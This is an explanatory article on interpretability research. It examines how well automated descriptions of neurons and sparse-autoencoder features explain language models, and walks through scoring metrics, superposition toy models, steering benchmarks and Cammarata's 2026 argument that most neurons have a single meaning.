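| Monday | 4 | 10 |
| rain | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 10 |
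| sun | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 1 and 5. The top of the fraction is 3 × 5 + (−1)(−5) + (−1) × 5 + (−1)(−5) = 20, and the bottom is √(12 × 100), or about 34.6, so the score is 0.58. Predicting 10 where the true activation is 4 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The wrong prediction on "Friday" does. If the text had contained "snow" instead of "Friday", the score would have been a perfect 1, although the description would have been just as wrong.

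Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the predictions account for, which is about a third in this example.

Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

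ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the predicted activations change the probabilities by 0.02 and the average changes them by 0.05, the score is 0.6. The score measures behaviour as well as activity, though only one neuron at a time. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found was a reasonable substitute.

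### The GPT-2 XL result and the figure of 1.7%

Most of the descriptions were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15, which means that a typical description accounts for about 2% of its neuron's variation. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and they fell sharply when Bills and colleagues tried the method on larger models. That drop is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on a modern model.

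People quote several figures for the share of neurons with good descriptions, and the figures differ mainly because the thresholds do.

| Score of at least | Share of neurons | Variation explained at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7% (about 5,200) | 49% |
| 0.718 | about 1.5% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% to 0.6% | 64% |

The often-quoted 1.7% is for the threshold of 0.7. The middle row is a check on that figure, since Atkinson and Feucht report that roughly 98.5% of the neurons scored below 0.718. For the threshold of 0.8, OpenAI gives "over 1,000" neurons. Later writers often report this as exactly 1,000, or 0.33%, but researchers who worked with the published data counted about 1,700, which is nearer 0.6%. Those 1,700 neurons are easy to confuse with the 1.7%, which is about three times as many neurons.

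Even a threshold of 0.7 is generous, since a description that just reaches it leaves about half of the neuron's variation unexplained. OpenAI adds that most of the neurons scoring at least 0.8 are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, and scores improved when it revised its descriptions after seeing counterexamples. So 1.7% is the share of neurons that one method could describe in 2023, and better methods might describe more.

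Bills and colleagues also tried to find directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests better units than neurons exist. But the procedure selects directions for being easy to explain, so the high average doesn't measure how much of the layer's activity such directions account for.

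### Why a high score can mislead

A neuron's description may fit only the kind of text it came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took several collections of text and found the sentences in each that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed from one collection to another. For example, the same neuron might seem to respond to football in news reports and to polite questions in forum posts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a possible cause.

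The inputs used to label neurons matter for finding flaws because a model may fail on inputs unlike them. If all the labels are based on web text, they may not describe what the neurons do when the model reads medical records.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring descriptions are accurate on ordinary sentences. They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fitted the description.

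On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday music class, but it was inactive on "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Randomly paired neurons and descriptions did far worse, so the descriptions contain real information. But an auditor who relied on them would often be wrong about even the best-explained 0.5% of the network.

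The original score could miss such errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the text for scoring. They used five excerpts on which the neuron was highly active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" turns up. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

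1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it claims is false.

Bills and colleagues chose text this way because many neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample might contain no activity to predict. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that this choice makes the score unreliable. They tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions with two checks. Starting from a correct description, they removed half of its labels at random to make it too narrow, or added false labels to make it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases.

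To see how a score can fail, suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 texts and the correct description fits exactly those 100. A description that is too narrow fits only 50 of them. One that is too broad fits all 100, plus 100 other texts on which the neuron is inactive.

| Score | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating texts that fit (recall) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
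| Share of fitting texts that activate the neuron (precision) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of all texts predicted correctly (accuracy) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation over all texts | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A description can be too broad and still score high on recall, or too narrow and still score high on precision. Accuracy hardly changes in either case because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the texts.

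Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which measures precision across many thresholds). Correlation passes only when researchers calculate it over a representative set of texts. It fails on the mixture of top and random texts that Bills and colleagues used. In the example above, five random texts would usually include none of the 100 false matches, so the score for the broad description would stay at 1.

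Checking a description only against a neuron's top examples measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that studies using paid raters typically do this. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing the checks as a minimum requirement for a score, so a score that passes isn't necessarily good.

Even a description that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly may describe something the model never uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this by copying activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

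The researchers applied the test to groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. The concepts they tested appeared in 27% of all descriptions. Copying the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions changed answers about as often as copying the same number of random neurons. Copying neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers changed answers more often than copying random ones, but much less often than copying neurons the researchers had chosen by measuring which were active on numbers. They found no task in which copying a single neuron changed the answer.

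The last finding alone would be weak evidence, because other neurons could have compensated for the change. But such compensation can't easily explain the result for groups, since the groups chosen by measured activity did change the model's answers. GPT-4's descriptions seem to have been poor guides to which neurons the model uses for a concept.

### Whether features cover more

If neurons are the wrong unit, we may learn little from these results about the features that SAEs find. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models. The largest had about 34 million features, and many of them had recognisable meanings. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reports this work, states that the set is far from complete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found features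 for only about 60% of them. Anthropic said that finding a full set of features with the same method would take far more computing power than it took to train the model.

The missing boroughs show why the first measure of coverage works badly for features. A network has a fixed number of neurons, so the share with good labels has a clear meaning, but the researcher chooses how many features an SAE has. Someone could label all 34 million features and still have none for some of the boroughs. Which features an SAE learns also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report a case in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

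Researchers therefore also measure how much of a layer's activity the features reconstruct:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is a layer's activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so their features miss up to 35%. The variance they do capture counts as explained only if someone has interpreted the features correctly.

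The missing part is easy to forget because many experiments put it back. When Jørgensen and Hansen steer a model with a feature, for example, they first calculate the reconstruction error,

e = h − ĥ

then change the feature's strength, rebuild the vector and add e to the result. They do this so that the only change is to the chosen feature. The steered model can therefore write good sentences partly because of information that no feature contains. Its fluency is no evidence that the features are complete.

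To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers leave the error out and pass only the reconstruction to the next layer. They then compare the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, with its loss when they replace the layer's activations with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2 / 10 = 98%, even though perplexity has risen from about 7.4 to 9.0, a clear decline in performance. The percentage is high mainly because the model performs so badly with the layer zeroed out.

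*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for GPT-4. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on the model, and it recovered about 98% of the loss. But with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. How much the SAE seems to capture therefore depends on the comparison.

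That test uses the features' exact strengths, which come from running the model, and not their written descriptions. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Paulo and Belrose had a language model predict the strength of every feature in one layer from its description and the surrounding text, then fed the predicted strengths back into the original model. The loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the layer's output with zeros. Each description may have been roughly right, but the combined errors across thousands of features were large enough to ruin the result. This is the most direct test so far of whether labels for single units together explain what a layer does, and these labels did not. More detailed descriptions might do better.

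### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Good scores for feature labels may not show that the features come from what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies produce gibberish and contain no learned concepts.

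Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description for each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. To score each description, the same model read texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and in the largest model the two sets of scores overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of models trained on chess had also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

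As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that "Tuesday" had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell nearly to the level of guessing. This suggests that the random networks' features come from their input vectors. A random network starts with the same vector each time "Tuesday" appears, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find a direction for it. "The word Tuesday" accurately describes the resulting feature, but that description could be found without looking inside a network.

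Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of the activity falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later features represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks.

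The trained models' features differ from those of random networks, but the usual scores don't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful but not sufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely make the same comparison with a random network. Their advice applies to any claim that a large percentage of features have good labels, since many of those labels could be for single words.

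Sparser features also make false claims harder to catch. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for scoring features, points out that a random text is a weak test of whether a description is too broad, and a weaker one as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Anthropic's scores for Claude 3 Sonnet used the mixture of top and random texts that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, adds that SAE features can themselves be polysemantic or redundant. If five features do the same job, labelling all five explains no more of the model than labelling one.

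### Comparisons with simpler methods

Two sets of comparisons in 2025 cast doubt on the idea that an incomplete set of features could still be the best tool available for some tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described the first in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe was almost perfect on both. A probe that could use only about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is the reconstruction error, since a probe limited to features can't use information the SAE has dropped. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

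Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong task for SAEs, because the team had chosen the concept in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona feature supports this argument. However, AuditBench also involved finding unknown behaviours, and SAE features helped little there. Searching for unknown concepts is a reasonable use of SAEs, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they do it reliably.

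The second comparison was about control. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests how well different methods make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did much worse than both.

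In their May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that wrong labels were a large part of the problem. AxBench used feature labels written by language models. If a feature is labeled "baseball" but represents team sports, steering with it will score low for baseball, even though the SAE has found something real.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the subject tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, and features that showed little sign of influencing the output, then kept the 50 best pairs. They repeated this for 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and steered Gemma 2 9B with the feature from each pair. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one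 strength for all.

With these labels, steering scored much higher than AxBench had reported for SAEs. On several forums it matched AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It still scored below prompting overall, but the gap on the concept rating alone had mostly closed. Removing the filter that selected features for their influence on the output made little difference. So the features with the best-matching tags tended to affect what the model wrote about. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons had mostly failed to predict such effects.

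The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because that result came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the old labels, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products. They call it controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking labels. If turning up a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label can't be just an accident of the texts collected.

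Their method gives better evidence for each label than a correlation score does, but it covers few features. Fifty pairs from each of 11 forums give 550 labelled features for a layer if no feature appears twice, which is about 0.4% of the roughly 131,000 features in that layer's SAE.

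## Why one neuron responds to several things

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders largely because of neurons like 4e:55. This neuron is in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Carter and colleagues found the baseball error. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Because these seemed to have nothing in common, 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

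A neuron may respond to both cats and cars because the network grouped unrelated things arbitrarily. In that case, researchers have to untangle the network before they can read it. If cats and cars instead share something that people failed to notice, researchers can read the neuron directly and just need a better description of it. Much of the field believed the grouping was arbitrary until October 2026, when Cammarata himself argued against that view.

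### Five features in two neurons

The case for arbitrary packing rests on the idea of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, and most of them are usually zero. The network has to compress the list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild the original:

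h = W · x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. To rebuild a feature, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = average of Σ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

A network might have to represent five equally important features with only two hidden numbers, which act as neurons. It could give two of the features a neuron each and drop the other three, or it could keep all five by pointing their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. These directions aren't at right angles, so each feature interferes with the others. The interference between two features equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. For each feature, this is about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

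When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five scores before ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU turns the negative scores into zero, which leaves a false 0.31 for each neighbour and a total squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without ReLU the error would be 1.5, so the scheme depends on the nonlinear function. Training can reduce the error further by adjusting the lengths of the columns and the bias b. If a feature that is present produces a score of 1.447 for itself and 0.447 for each neighbour, a bias of −0.447 turns these scores into exactly 1 and 0, so two neurons can represent any one of five on-or-off features without error.

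Problems arise when two features are present together. With columns of length 1 and no bias, features 1 and 3 push h in nearly opposite directions, so each scores only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, scores 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post for general readers, describes the same risk with the example of a network that might represent "dog" and "heart" together in the same way as "apple".

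Overlapping therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. The next table compares the two arrangements when each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. For each feature it drops, the network does best by always outputting p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

| Chance that a feature is present | Average error, two features kept | Average error, five features overlapping |
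|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.18 |

Elhage and colleagues saw this change in training. When features were common, their networks kept only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks began to overlap them, sometimes arranging them in pentagons.

Most concepts appear in only a small share of text. Few pages mention bullet trains, for example. A large network also has far more than two dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the space can hold far more than 4,096 directions with this little interference.

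### What superposition does to a single neuron

These are the activations of the two neurons in the pentagon when one feature is present:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If feature 2 is cats and feature 3 is cars, the inputs that most activate neuron 2 will be a mixture of cats and cars. An activation of 0.31 in neuron 1 could come from feature 2, feature 5 or a weak version of feature 1. Reading both neurons together resolves the ambiguity, which is why an SAE learns directions across a whole layer.

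Rotating the pentagon changes the mixture of features each neuron responds to, but it leaves every angle between features unchanged, so the loss stays the same. In this toy network, we therefore can't infer anything about how two features are related from the fact that they share a neuron.

Neurons in real networks are less interchangeable. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the layer would change what it computes. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's units, the units lost most of their match with human concepts. Real networks clearly have some tendency to represent recognisable things in single neurons, but researchers disagree about how strong it is.

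A neuron can also respond to several things without superposition. For example, a network with two features and two neurons could store the features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticizes researchers and funders for often treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition and that superposition would produce neurons like 4e:55, but it can't show that this is what happened in 4e:55.

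*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers, where earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at various angles. The SAEs found detectors for some angles that no single neuron seemed to cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to understand. Superposition predicts both results, so they are some evidence for it. But an SAE can also split a neuron with one general meaning into several narrower features, because narrower features make a sparser description, so a split alone doesn't show that the neuron responded to unrelated things.

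### The V-shape explanation

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had also started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, and he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Cammarata now describes 4e:55 as a neuron that detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the network.

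A common theme is easy to find after the fact, so the images that nobody used to define the neuron matter most. Pool tables and trains are good evidence because nobody would have predicted them from "cat" or "car". Images that don't activate the neuron are also evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

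"V shape" might be too broad a description of what the neuron detects, just as "animal" would be too broad for a unit that responds only to pets. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a more modest claim than calling it simply a V detector. A fair test would measure the neuron's response to V shapes without cats or cars, and to cats and cars without V shapes.

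Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition inside a circuit. The 2020 article described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah had thought that later neurons recover the car from that combination, much as the toy network recovers feature 2 from its two neurons. He now says nothing later in the network uses the combination. It was the only such circuit they showed, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure. This weakens the original argument considerably but doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere.

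His more direct evidence comes from training new networks. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that newer networks use to help their deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. On this account, the old network's late layers were messy because of flaws in its design, and weak tools made them look worse.

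He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks put unrelated things in the same neuron because they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, he says, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has several for particular kinds of car.

This comparison bears directly on the superposition account because it varies the supposed cause of the packing. But even a small image classifier with 1,000 classes may not need more features than it has neurons. A language model must handle far more names, phrases and facts, so it has a greater need to overlap them. The results from image networks therefore can't settle what happens in language models.

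### How a neuron's meaning can grow

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron that detects one thing comes to respond to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects the first and last of these, which might seem unrelated to somebody who saw only the finished neuron.

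He traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which described CLIP's neurons as "multi-faceted", meaning they respond to several distinct cases. At that time he hadn't watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to understand. He says they too came to respond to related subjects.

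Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the person or tool studying them misses the connection. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes one of the essay's examples. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. In another case, a neuron for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated things. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. His tool missed this because it examined only earlier text.

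Under superposition, the features that can best share a neuron are those that rarely occur together, whatever they mean, so retraining the network could pair cats with something else. If recursive generalization is the cause instead, the features should be related, and intermediate versions of the network should show how the connection arose. The history of the "iy" neuron is therefore better evidence than a clever description of the finished neuron. Stronger evidence would come from taking a random sample of neurons, predicting from an early version of the network how their meanings will expand, and then checking later versions.

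A neuron can contribute to mistakes even if it has one general meaning. InceptionV1 had one detector for sharks' mouths and baseball stitching, and another for air tanks and locomotive engines. The things in each pair look clearly alike, so Cammarata could describe either detector as having one general meaning. The network made mistakes because it grouped things its users needed it to distinguish. Understanding the shared meaning could help an auditor predict such mistakes, but wouldn't stop the neuron from contributing to them.

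### What the audits counted

Cammarata's audits of language models gave much higher figures than earlier work had suggested. He recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model with open weights, his estimates are for "neuron poles":

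| What the pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the token's vector, g and u, after passing g through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

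If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the token's vector, so strong positive and strong negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different texts, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

Counting each pole separately also changes what the percentage means. A neuron with "Norway" at one end and "invoices" at the other would count as two poles with one job each, not as one polysemantic neuron. If 90% of poles had one job and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at both ends, and those two jobs might still be unrelated. GPT-2 XL uses an older activation function whose output never falls much below zero, so in practice its neurons have just one pole. Its 70% is therefore effectively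 a share of neurons, while Qwen's 90% is a share of poles.

The GPT-2 figure is the only one of these for which the sampling error is easy to work out:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 66% to 74%, or roughly 203,000 to 227,000 neurons in the whole model. The sample is large enough that sampling error is a small problem.

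Errors in judgement could matter more. An auditor might recognise every neuron with one meaning but also pass a fifth of the others, perhaps by finding a theme that is too general. The true share s would then satisfy s + 0.2 · (1 − s) = 0.7, which gives 62.5%, outside the confidence interval. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, but independent raters using a written definition might reveal it.

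The 70% and the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that scored well in 2023 describe the same model but measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons whose written description predicted their activations with a correlation of at least 0.7. A neuron can have a single meaning and still fail that test, or pass it with several meanings. A neuron active only on "Monday" has one meaning, but the description "days of the week" scored just 0.58 for it in the earlier example. The description "cat faces and car fronts" might predict 4e:55 quite well, though it names two things. Some of the difference also reflects better descriptions, because the tools have improved. thezvi thinks the essay makes an important contribution but warns that it doesn't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

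### The dispute over weak activations and "one meaning"

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding single neurons won't reveal what they do in combination. Nanda has no obvious reason to protect the rival approach, since his own team gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

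The "iy" neuron shows why people can disagree about the definition even when they agree on the data. Cammarata would treat it as one neuron whose meanings share an origin. An auditor who wants to know what the model is processing might reasonably count two meanings, since spelling and home repairs are different subjects. The shared origin explains why one neuron responds to both, but the auditor can't use it to determine which one is present.

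Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices. He mentions that an auditor might count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He also says that including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When he counts only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that these samples are fairly small. He included an overall figure partly because early readers wanted one, and he advises against relying on its exact value.

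The answer could depend on how an auditor treats weak activations. In the pentagon, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and only 0.31 for features 2 and 5. An auditor who ignored everything below 0.5 would conclude that the neuron's positive pole responds to only one feature. But the network stores five features in two neurons, and the weaker activations are necessary to represent features 2 and 5 accurately. A high share of poles that seem to respond to only one feature is therefore compatible with superposition, unless the weak activations turn out to be unimportant.

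Despite this objection, if most strong activations have a recognisable meaning, inspecting neurons is more useful than many researchers had assumed, whether or not networks also use superposition. Cammarata goes further and proposes that networks learn only by grouping related things, or that exceptions are too rare to matter for research. The audits don't establish that. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic essay about his work, warns that he might be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

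Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 feed-forward neurons each, which gives about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2% to 4% of these are not understood, an auditor is left with roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained poles, and a dangerous behaviour could involve some of them.

Goodfire also has a financial interest in showing that people can understand neural networks. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI later held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. The financial interest is a good reason to want somebody outside the company to repeat the audits, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

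### Evidence published after the essay

Goodfire released the promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Because it uses a different model and different measures, its results don't directly test the 90% figure.

They tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert networks to zero on each run. The loss rose by only 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the perplexity from about 7.4 to 7.8. Zeroing a weak activation does more harm in the pentagon. When feature 2 is present, setting neuron 1's activation of 0.31 to zero raises the squared error from 0.19 to 0.32.

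This is the best answer so far to the worry that weak activations contain unnoticed superposition. It suggests that on typical text, the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. But an average over typical text can conceal large losses on unusual inputs, just as removing AlexNet's bed unit barely changed its overall accuracy. Anyone looking for a rare failure should repeat the test on inputs where it occurs.

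Tigges and colleagues also changed the definition of a neuron's meaning. They looked at which earlier parts of the model made the neuron active and which later parts used its output, rather than whether the texts that activate it seem similar. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the connections give a reason for grouping texts that doesn't depend on a person finding a theme. It doesn't show that every neuron has one meaning, and the researchers say that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes, which an audit of only its main mode would miss.

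They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage activates the neuron, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron with activations predicted from its description, where it is highly active | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing it |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

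The first test is fairly easy because, as EleutherAI has noted, random text is a weak check on whether a description is too broad. The second is more demanding because the predictions must replace the neuron's actual activations inside the model, but it covers only the range where neurons are easiest to describe. The percentage also leaves out any damage that the researchers' method couldn't have repaired. The third test shows that the agents understood something that raises a neuron's activation, but not that they knew everything that does.

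Researchers outside Goodfire have found other reasons to return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Needing only a few active units to describe each computation was supposed to be an important advantage of SAEs. But a small set of neurons could still be hard to interpret.

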